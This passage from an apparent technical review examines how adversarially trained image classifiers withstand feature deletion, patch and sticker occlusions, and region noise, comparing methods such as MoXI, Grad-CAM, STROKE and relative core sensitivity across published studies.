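For the two ears alone it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the negative sign means that they duplicate each other. In the insertion version, the best feature to add next is the one with the highest sum of its individual effect and its interaction with the features already chosen. Sumiyasu and colleagues showed that maximising this sum is the same as maximising the output after adding the feature, so nobody has to compute an interaction explicitly. A similar argument gives the deletion version:

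1. Split the image into 14 by 14 patches.
2. Remove each remaining patch in turn, on its own, and record the confidence in the correct class.
3. Make permanent the removal that lowers the confidence most.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

Removing all 196 patches this way would take 19,306 forward passes, but the median run ended after ten patches, or about 1,900 passes. The network can process each round's candidates as one batch. On one graphics card, deletion took an average of 1.34 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds for Grad-CAM and 17.9 seconds for Shapley values estimated from 200 samples.

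An experiment illustrating redundancy used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square and a network trained to add up the distinct ones, so that 2, 2, 1 and 5 make 8. In every test image the largest digit appeared twice. With two or three of the four digits visible, accuracy was higher when the digits were chosen by MoXI than by Shapley value, which tends to select both copies of the largest digit.

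The procedure is greedy, so it can still miss a redundant pair. In the example with the tail, the first round removes the tail because neither ear matters on its own, and an attacker limited to two features fails again. MoXI does better when the duplication is imperfect. If the second ear is worth 0.9 and several features worth 0.05 each replace the tail, covering the first ear lowers the output by 0.1, so MoXI removes that ear first. In the next round, covering the second ear lowers the output by 0.9. A one-at-a-time ranking would have put the second ear last.

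The main experiments used a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Attention rollout, one of the alternative rankings, estimates how much each patch contributes by multiplying the transformer's attention weights across layers.

| Ranking | Accuracy with 10% of patches removed | Accuracy with only 4% of patches visible |
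|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 16% | 90% |
| Grad-CAM | about 79% | 2% |
| attention rollout | about 79% | 4% |
| Shapley values | not stated | 25% |

The middle column can be read as attack success rates, which are 84% for MoXI and about 21% for Grad-CAM on the same network and images. A tester who used only Grad-CAM would have badly underestimated the network's weakness. However, these figures come from removing patches from the transformer's input entirely, and a sticker can't do that because it always adds content. MoXI also did better on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, where patches can't be removed this way.

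The two columns also measure different things. The insertion runs often selected background patches, such as the sea around a duck, while the deletion runs mostly selected patches on the duck. The deletion order is the relevant one for an attack because, in the example with the ears, an attacker has to cover both ears, since one is enough to recognise the cat.

Sumiyasu and colleagues then corrupted the patches in deletion order instead of removing them. Under heavy Gaussian noise or fog, accuracy again fell fastest when the patches were corrupted in MoXI's order. MoXI chose that order for removal, so a search that tested noise at every step would probably have lowered accuracy further. With a PGD perturbation of l2 size 1.0, accuracy fell slightly faster in attention rollout's order, so the best ranking depends on the corruption, as it did for the linear classifier. The perturbation was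 largest in the patches that attention rollout ranked highly, while it was large in both the first and the last patches of MoXI's order.

### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

The networks in those experiments had standard training. There is reason to expect gradient rankings, at least, to work better after adversarial training. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by the size of their gradients. They then built one data set that kept only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that kept only the bottom k%, with the remaining pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each data set, which let it adapt to the missing pixels, and subtracted the bottom-k% network's test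 accuracy from the top-k% network's. A positive difference means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Ranking pixels by gradient did worse than ranking them at random. For adversarially trained ResNets, the difference was positive and grew with the training budget. Simpler networks gave mixed results. Without adversarial training, their gradients were useful on photographs of house numbers but no better than chance on pictures of clothing.

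This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore also built images in which they knew which part identified the class. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they were using the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks were large on both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks were large only on the digit.

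When the digit was always in the top half, the ordinary networks' gradients were confined to that half too. Shah and colleagues concluded that an ordinary network's gradients "leak", meaning that they are large wherever the digit could appear in other images. They proved that, on a simplified version of the data, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might be.

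Choosing which pixels to cover by gradient size can bias a comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The mask will often cover the pixels the adversarially trained network relies on but miss those the ordinary network relies on. The ordinary network may then look more robust only because the attack on it was less well targeted. A search that uses only the network's outputs, such as MoXI's, avoids this bias.

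### Why the maps become sparse

Adversarial training also visibly changes a network's gradient maps. The maps of ordinary networks look like random noise, while those of adversarially trained networks are mostly dark, with a few bright pixels along the outlines of objects.

The linear classifier suggests why. Its absolute weights sum to 19, and the worst l-infinity perturbation lowers its total by epsilon times that sum. The ninety minor features contribute 9 of the 19, so dropping them would nearly halve the damage. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved that, under mild assumptions, training one-layer networks against such perturbations tends to push the weights of weak features towards zero. They also measured the effect in deeper networks with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches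 1 when a single pixel has the whole score. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index for integrated gradients by 0.081. A penalty on the absolute weights raised it by 0.022 and reduced accuracy more.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They let the data and the width grow while epsilon shrinks, and proved that the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

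$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

The integral is the average sum of absolute gradients over the data, and [f] measures the network's complexity. Penalising a sum of absolute values is a standard way to make most of those values tiny. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training and requires weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to shrink as epsilon shrinks. The evidence for deep networks is experimental. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of near-zero gradients grew with the training budget, though few were exactly zero.

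Training against l2 perturbations did not make the maps sparser. The toy classifier is consistent with this, since the damage from the worst l2 perturbation is proportional to the l2 norm of the weights, and dropping all ninety minor features would only reduce that norm from 3.30 to 3.16. But in Shah and colleagues' networks, l2 training did place the gradients on the digit and not on the pattern. Sparsity and correct placement therefore seem to be separate results of adversarial training.

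### What a cleaner map is evidence for

If the gradient is near zero at a pixel, a sufficiently small change there barely moves the score. A sparse gradient map is good evidence of this insensitivity to small changes, but of little else. In the example with the ears, the map is blank at the two features that decide the label. A map can also be sparse for a class the model does not predict. Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird, and the adversarially trained networks gave sparser, more structured maps for those classes too.

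In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps steadier under image noise, but that the maps could still change a lot when the network's scores hardly changed. To reduce these changes, they blurred the feature maps after the network's first block and added the result back to the originals during adversarial training.

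| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of input gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| map change relative to score change, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| the same, clothing pictures | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| deletion score of integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| the same, clothing pictures | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

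Smoothing recovered more than half of the lost stability on the clothing pictures and almost none on CIFAR-10. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the smoothed network's maps easiest to understand, 27% chose the plain adversarially trained network's maps, and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

The deletion scores and the students' preferences don't establish whether the maps are more accurate. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and Bhusal and colleagues take a higher score to mean a more faithful map. But each column comes from a different network, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.49 could equally mean that the adversarially trained network is easier to break by removing pixels, a weakness that matters for robustness testing.

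People tend to prefer maps that match the object, but the model may rely on something else. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph in which integrated gradients highlight both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf beneath it, and they argue that such context can contribute to a prediction. A map restricted to the butterfly would match the core region better but might describe the model less accurately. Some tidy maps hardly depend on the model. Shah and colleagues cite earlier checks in which maps from several popular methods, including integrated gradients, stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights or labels.

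Blanking the pattern beside the digit gave stronger evidence than any map because it showed how the network responded to a changed input. A tester can do the same with photographs by covering the highlighted pixels and then, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen ones. If covering the highlighted pixels changes the label far more often, the network is sensitive to the pixels ranked highest. If both masks change the label about equally often, the tester should try other rankings and a greedy search before calling the network robust.

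## Occluding important regions

Adversarially trained networks tend to withstand occlusions placed by a fixed rule somewhat better than ordinary networks do, but they can fail sooner when an attacker searches directly for placements that fool them.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

In 2019, Wu and colleagues wanted one digital attack that could stand in for many physical ones, such as printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition or stickers that disguise a stop sign. These physical attacks all cover a small part of the object, so the team chose the two-step rectangle attack described above, which uses a plain grey rectangle to find a position and then optimises the rectangle's contents.

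The sliding step is the same as in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion maps, except that it records the loss instead of the class score. On face photographs it moves five pixels at a time, which cuts the 21,875 positions of a 100 by 50 rectangle to 875. Each position still costs a forward pass. The faster version computes the gradient of the loss once and, for every candidate rectangle R, adds up the squared gradients inside it:

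$$\text{sensitivity}(R)=\sum_{i\in R}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

It then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the largest sums, or at 10 positions on the smaller traffic-sign images. For the linear classifier with a hundred features, this sum is proportional to the square of ‖w_S‖₂, so the mask with the largest sum is the one where the smallest l2 change flips the label. Choosing positions by this sum therefore suits an attacker who can put any content in the mask better than one who can only use grey.

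### PGD-trained networks against stickers

Wu and colleagues first tested existing defences against existing physical attacks, which they simulated on digital images. They used a face recogniser for ten people and a classifier for 16 kinds of traffic sign. They trained versions of both with PGD at several values of epsilon, including "curriculum" versions in which epsilon doubled in stages up to 32/255. They also tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

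In the eyeglass attack, the attacker optimises the colours inside a mask that is shaped like eyeglass frames and covers 6.5% of the pixels. The most robust PGD-trained network had less than 70% accuracy on clean images and less than 40% against strong versions of this attack. After 1,000 rounds of the sticker attack on 40 photographs of stop signs, the ordinary network classified 10 correctly (25%) and the best PGD-trained network classified 17 correctly (42.5%).

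PGD training did protect the networks against PGD attacks. Against 20 rounds of PGD at 8/255, a curriculum-trained face network kept 73.6% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to 0%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had prepared the networks for the wrong kind of change.

Another attack uses a few training images to optimise a single square patch that pushes any image towards a chosen label, then pastes the patch at random positions. The table lists accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers.

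| Network | Faces: no patch | 5% | 10% | 20% | Signs: no patch | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| PGD-trained, curriculum to 16/255 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 95.4% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| trained on rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% |

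PGD training improved accuracy on traffic signs at every patch size, by 11 to 18 points in these columns. On faces, all eight PGD-trained networks did worse than the ordinary one at the 5% patch size, with accuracies between 21.8% and 57.4%. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this, since one of the eight had 97.9% clean accuracy and still fell to 52.5%. At 20%, all eight did better than the ordinary network, but most were not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten people.

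In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) ran the rectangle attack on CIFAR-10 networks. As the rectangle grew, networks trained with PGD or its variant TRADES did no better than an ordinary network.

### Training on the rectangle

For the networks in the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues used standard adversarial training but replaced norm-bounded perturbations with the rectangle attack. The training rectangles covered about 10% of a face image, but the networks also resisted somewhat larger patches. Accuracy was 97.2% against patches covering 15% of the image and 81.2% at 20%, then fell to 24.2% at 25%.

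The robustness gained by training on rectangles also carried over to other shapes. The sticker attack on stop signs uses several small rectangles at fixed positions. Against it, the network trained on single 7 by 7 squares kept 90.5% accuracy when the training positions were chosen by exhaustive search and 84% when they were chosen by gradient. The face networks trained on rectangles were also much more robust to eyeglass frames than the PGD-trained ones. On clean traffic signs, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with exhaustive search and to 95.8% with gradient-guided search, while the face networks lost almost no accuracy on clean images. In 2020, Rao, Stutz and Schiele similarly trained networks on patches whose locations they had also optimised.

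These results suggest that networks can learn to resist occlusion. The PGD-trained networks had the same architectures and training photographs, and lacked only examples of occlusion.

### Trying every position

Wu and colleagues used a plain grey rectangle to choose the position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patterns nearly everywhere in the image. They moved square patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide across a grid of 112 by 112 points, spaced two pixels apart. Their data set, PatchMap, records the predicted label and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50 at each point. A trial on 50 images with one-pixel spacing gave the same results, probably because the network's first layer also moves in steps of two pixels.

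The size of the sweep is less clear. The preprint describes 50,000 images and ten patches, which would take about 19 billion forward passes, but reports only 110 million. The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (December 2025) also lists 2,000 images and two patches, "Plate" and "Guitar", named after the labels they are designed to produce. These smaller figures would take about 118 million passes, excluding positions where the patch would overhang the edge, so they are probably correct.

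This table gives the share of correctly classified images for which at least one position changes the label.

| Patch width | Share of image | Plate | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The smallest patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, rather than the 2% or so given in both versions. This makes the last row more striking than Kimhi and colleagues suggest. Some caution is still needed, because the two patches were the most effective of ten in the 50-image trial, and the journal version reports exactly the same 84% and 94% for that trial as for the full sweep. It also gives the average fall in confidence for the large Plate as 0.62 at the worst position but 0.63 at random positions, which is impossible if both averages cover the same images.

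### Placing a patch by segmentation

A full sweep takes thousands of queries per image, so Kimhi and colleagues also proposed a rule that needs none. A segmentation network labels every pixel as part of some object or as background. If b is the background probability it gives to each pixel, the rule puts the patch where it covers the most "object":

$$(k^\star,\ell^\star)=\arg\max_{k,\ell}\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{patch at }(k,\ell)}\big(1-b_{ij}\big)$$

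The rule uses no information from the network under attack, so it targets something like the core region, which may differ from the important features. Kimhi and colleagues compared it with random placement and with the best of four fixed offsets from the centre. The table shows attack success rates for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

| Patch | Ordinary: random | Fixed | Guided | Adversarially trained: random | Fixed | Guided |
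|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Typewriter, 50 pixels | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Typewriter, 25 pixels | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

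Guided placement was the most effective in every row, and the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one in every column. For the large Plate, its advantage was only 3 points with random placement and 7 with guided placement. With the 25-pixel patches, its failure rate was about half to two thirds of the ordinary network's.

Kimhi and colleagues report a headline gain of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement, "including adversarially trained ResNet-50". On that network, the large Plate patch gains 8 points over fixed placement but only 3 over random, and the gain over random across all six patches is 2 to 6 points. The gain over random never exceeds 7 points on any network in their results, ordinary or robust. Fixed offsets are a weak baseline because they did worse than random placement nearly everywhere.

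The rule also achieves only a small part of what a search for the best position could. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the large Plate succeeds on 39% of images when placed at random, 46% with guidance and 84% at the best position. Most of the worst positions lie on the object, but guidance can miss them because much of the object is harmless to cover. In a picture of a dog, for example, covering the head matters more than covering the body. The journal version suggests another reason: a patch can do harm as a new object in the scene, in which case it may work as well beside the dog as on it. Kimhi and colleagues did not search over positions for the adversarially trained network, so the 39% reported for that network is weak evidence of how often it would fail at the worst position.

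### Patches made for other networks

PatchMap's patches do more than cover part of the image, because each is optimised to produce a particular label. They come from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), in which Pintor, Angioni and colleagues optimised ten patches against three ordinary networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), under random shifts and rotations, so that the patches would also work on networks the attacker had never seen. The researchers then pasted the patches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested 127 networks.

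| Network | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy with patch | Patch produces its intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet, ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

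The robust networks lost 21% to 28% of their original accuracy, and the ordinary ones lost 27% to 41%. The last network in the table was trained with the same method as the one in PatchMap. It lost 28%, close to the 27% average for PatchMap's three large patches when placed at random.

As the last column shows, the robust networks hardly ever gave the label the pattern was designed to produce, so most of their errors probably came from hiding the object or adding clutter. A ready-made patch affects an adversarially trained network more like a plain covering than like an optimised one. The eyeglass attack, which optimised its colours against the network being tested, did far more damage.

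Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patterns onto the images. Across all 127 networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under these patches almost perfectly. It predicted accuracy under the optimised patches less well, and the adversarially trained networks kept more accuracy than their clean accuracy would predict. Adversarial training therefore helps against transferred patches, although Pintor and colleagues note that it helps more against the perturbations used in training.

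### Searching with scratches

STROKE, published in October 2026, searches against the network itself but needs no gradients. Gupta and colleagues let the attacker see only the network's probabilities and paint only solid-coloured rectangles, usually 24 by 2 pixels. The attack tries to lower the network's confidence in its original label:

1. Draw 25 random strokes, each with its own position, angle and colour. Test each on the current image and keep the one that leaves the confidence lowest.
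2. Repeat until the strokes reach the coverage limit.
3. Remove one stroke, leave the others in place, and test 25 random replacements. Accept a replacement only if it lowers the confidence further.
4. Move on to the next stroke and repeat step 3 until the label changes or the attack has used 10,000 queries.

Step 3 helps most when the attack can cover only a small area. With slightly shorter strokes on an ordinary ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at a nominal 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. At 2% coverage, the full attack also succeeded on 95.2% to 100% of images for six other ordinary networks. When Gupta and colleagues reran the rival attacks on the same hardware, STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for a search over single patches and 22.5 for a search over irregular pieces. In a small physical trial, photographing the altered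 images with a phone from 20 centimetres away reduced the success rate from 99% to 46%.

Their experiments also separate the effects of shape and fill, with the nominal coverage held at 2%:

| Covering | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 by 2 strokes, random colours | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| 24 by 2 strokes, all white | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| 18 by 2 strokes, random colours | 99.4% | 96.8% |
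| 6 by 6 squares, random colours | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| circles of similar area, random colours | 96.8% | 96.6% |

Neither choice makes much difference here. Even white strokes succeed more than 90% of the time, so an attacker who can search for where to put the strokes hardly needs an elaborate fill. Solid colours are also useful for testing because they contain no hidden pattern, which makes it easier to attribute a classifier's failure to what the strokes cover.

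Gupta and colleagues then attacked networks with defences:

| Network | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (l2, epsilon 3) | 100% | 381 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (l-infinity, 4/255) | 100% | 243 |
| BagNet-17 with PatchGuard | 55.2% | 4,817 |

PatchGuard is designed to defend against patches by limiting how much any small area can influence the output. Without this protection, the adversarially trained networks failed on every image, after less than half as many queries as the ordinary network needed.

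The 2% limit, however, applies only to the batch average. An image leaves the search once its label changes, but its few strokes still count towards the average. If half the images change label at 0.5% coverage, the others can reach 3.5% before the average reaches 2%. This probably inflates the success rate on images whose labels are hard to change. It can't explain much of the result for the l-infinity network, because each new stroke uses 25 queries. The average of 243 queries therefore allows about ten strokes, which cover at most 1% of the image.

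A more likely explanation is that adversarially trained networks start closer to a mistake. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on images that both classified correctly. Average confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Confidence isn't the same as margin, but when a network gives the right class 56%, a smaller drop is enough for another class to overtake it. STROKE also counts any change from the network's first answer as a success, so its 100% success rate may include images that the adversarially trained networks had misclassified from the start. The result shows that norm-bounded training gave no protection against this attack, but not that the training made the networks depend on fewer regions.

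### Covering large areas without a search

Occlusions placed without a search can be far larger and do less harm. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) compared ordinary convolutional networks with a vision transformer and with RepLKNet, a convolutional network whose filters span unusually large areas. It removed random parts of the image, parts of the foreground object or parts of the background. When half the image was removed at random, typical convolutional networks failed badly, while the transformer and RepLKNet kept much more of their accuracy. RepLKNet noticeably outperformed the transformer when parts of the object were removed, and gradually overtook it under random removal as the missing share became extreme.

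Yet STROKE changed the label of a vision transformer on 95.2% of images with a nominal coverage of 2%, and on 91.4% with only white paint. The two tests used different networks and images, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester who saw the transformer classify images correctly after half of each was removed at random would have learned very little about how it performs when the most damaging 2% is covered. Neither test involved adversarial training, so robust networks should be compared with ordinary ones of the same design.

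### Covering the highest-ranked pixels

Deletion curves are the most direct test of reliance on important features. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that masking the top 0.1% of pixels changed the labels of 18% of ordinary ImageNet images, and masking the top 0.4% (about 200 pixels in a 224 by 224 image) changed 33%. The same masking changed 71% to 97% of labels on images that an attack had already altered, so it can be used to detect such attacks. Many adversarial images evidently depend on a few pixels even more than clean images do.

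Nourelahi and colleagues ran this kind of test on five convolutional designs, each in an ordinary version and one adversarially trained with PGD, using up to nine attribution methods. For each design, they used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly. They turned pixels grey in the order the attribution method ranked them, 448 at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence in the target class. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster. The PGD-trained versions had significantly smaller areas with all three families of methods: those based on gradients, those based on the last layer's feature maps (such as Grad-CAM), and those that mask or blur parts of the image.

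The score depends heavily on a network's confidence before any pixels are covered, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that adversarially trained networks are more fragile when their important pixels are covered. Suppose that covering pixels lowers both ResNet-50s' confidence to zero in a straight line, from 0.56 for the adversarially trained network and 0.89 for the other. The areas under the curves are then 0.28 and 0.445. The adversarially trained network's score is 37% lower, even though both networks lose the same fraction of their initial confidence at every step.

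Nourelahi and colleagues found that the scores correlated strongly with average confidence, and they concluded that the deletion test is biased in favour of robust networks. They were grading explanations, so a fast fall in confidence counted as a good result. Their insertion curves support this conclusion, because the ordinary networks had larger areas under the curve, as would be expected if the robust networks were less confident.

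Accuracy curves avoid this problem, at least partly, because both networks start at 100% on images that both classify correctly. Bhusal and colleagues' accuracy-based deletion scores show no clear pattern, and they used integrated gradients to rank features by importance. Given what Shah and colleagues found about gradients, this method may simply identify important features more accurately in a robust network.

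Grad-CAM would probably make the comparison fairer. Nourelahi and colleagues found that gradient-based maps located the labelled object significantly better for robust networks than for standard ones, while maps in the Grad-CAM family located it about equally well for both. Grad-CAM was also among the three methods that reduced confidence fastest, averaged over the ten networks, so it makes a reasonably strong attack. A tester could cover the same number of Grad-CAM-ranked pixels for both networks, plot accuracy instead of confidence, and group the images by their starting margin. If the adversarially trained network still failed more often at equal margins, low confidence could no longer explain the difference.

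## Adding noise to important regions

Noise degrades a region without hiding it. Researchers have mainly used it to test whether a network depends more on the object in a photograph or on the background. In several of these tests, adversarially trained networks depended on the background more than ordinary networks did, especially after training against l2 perturbations.

### The region-noise test

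If noise on a region lowers accuracy, the network was using that region. Testing this on the object and the background separately requires an outline of the object in every image. Moayeri and colleagues collected such outlines for RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, which they merged into ten broader classes such as "bird", "ship" and "truck". They apply the region-noise formula given earlier to the object alone, then to the background alone. They average accuracy over all draws and noise levels to get a_fg under object noise and a_bg under background noise.

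The researchers tested each network on about 5,000 images, with ten draws of noise per image at each of seven noise levels, for a total of about 350,000 trials per network. The networks originally classified images into ImageNet's thousand classes, so they fitted a new final layer for the ten classes and left all other weights unchanged. Every network then classified more than 90% of the clean images correctly. Because the test averages over draws, it measures the effect of typical noise, not of the worst draw an attacker could pick.

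### Why the gap needs normalising

The gap a_bg − a_fg can mislead as a measure of reliance on the object, because a network that withstands noise well has a small gap whichever regions it relies on. Suppose one network has 98% accuracy under background noise and 94% under object noise, while another has 70% and 50%. The second network's gap is five times as large, but its error rate is less than twice as high under object noise as under background noise (50% against 30%), while the first network's is three times as high (6% against 2%).

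Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) divides the gap by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy ā = (a_fg + a_bg)/2. If ā is at most one half, the gap is largest when a_fg is 0 and a_bg is 2ā, which makes it 2ā. If ā is above one half, a_bg reaches its ceiling of 1 first. Then a_fg is 2ā − 1 and the gap is 2(1 − ā). One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

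The score runs from −1 (only background noise matters) to 1 (only object noise matters). It is 0.5 for the first network above and 0.25 for the second.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of all the groups Moayeri and colleagues tested, well below ordinary ResNets. The ranking was almost the same when they gave the noise a fixed l2 size, so differences in area between objects and backgrounds don't explain it. Painting the background grey also hurt the adversarially trained ResNets more than most other networks. Networks of several designs were often more sensitive to background noise on pictures of ships and birds, where Grad-CAM highlighted water and twigs.

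### Relative core sensitivity, with an example

RIVAL10 covers only 20 of ImageNet's classes, and refitting the final layer may change which features a network uses. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, avoided both problems by making masks for nearly all thousand classes. Outlining objects by hand in so many images would have been very expensive, so they took the five neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to each class and showed heatmaps of each neuron's activity to crowd workers, who judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. The workers assigned 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to the object itself. An image's core mask combines the slightly enlarged heatmaps of the neurons assigned to its class's object, and the rest of the image counts as non-core.

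These masks only approximate the core region, because they can miss parts of the object that none of the five neurons responds to. They also come from a robust network, which might bias the comparison in favour of other robust networks.

The test uses a single noise level, σ = 0.25, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 epsilon. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) has the same formula as RFS, but replaces a_bg with "core accuracy" (accuracy with noise outside the core) and a_fg with "spurious accuracy" (accuracy with noise on the core). Each accuracy is named for the region without added noise, so core accuracy is high when a network can classify images from the core region alone.

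An ordinary ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.47% and a spurious accuracy of 57.59%. The gap is 26.88 points and the average is 71.03%. The largest gap possible at that average is 2 × (100 − 71.03) = 57.94 points, so

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{26.88}{57.94}\approx 0.46$$

A ResNet-50 trained against l2 perturbations with an epsilon of 3 has accuracies of 76.90% and 56.26%, which gives 20.64/66.84 ≈ 0.31. By this measure, the robust network relies less on the core region.

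| Network | Clean accuracy | Noise outside core | Noise on core | RCS | RCS from accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, l2 epsilon 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, l2 epsilon 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 85.4% | 78.7% | 48.2% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18, l2 epsilon 1 | 86.4% | 75.4% | 39.1% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
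| ResNet-18, l2 epsilon 3 | 80.8% | 72.8% | 48.0% | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Singla and colleagues report that adversarial training lowers the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. In their table, the entire drop comes from the two networks trained with an epsilon of 3. Those trained with an epsilon of 1 score slightly higher than their normally trained counterparts.

Some of the fall also reflects lower clean accuracy. When the average accuracy is above one half, the formula equals the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. Images that a network misclassifies even without noise add to both error rates, which cancels in the difference but not in the sum, so they move the score towards zero. The last column removes them by using only the accuracy lost to noise. For the ordinary ResNet-50 this is (34.63 − 7.75)/(34.63 + 7.75) ≈ 0.63. On this measure, adversarial training slightly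 raises the ResNet-50's reliance on the core region and lowers the ResNet-18's. Six networks are too few to establish how adversarial training affects this reliance in general, but a tester should report clean accuracy and both accuracy drops next to any RCS value.

This problem is smaller on RIVAL10, where the robust ResNets had clean accuracies of 92% to 97%, compared with 95% to 99% for ordinary ones.

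### Twenty adversarially trained ResNets

The largest study of the question is by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They tested a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against l2 perturbations with budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, and against l-infinity perturbations with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, each divided by 255. Two designs, two norms and five budgets make twenty networks, which they compared with ordinary versions of both designs. (An l2 budget of 5, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each value by about 3/255.)

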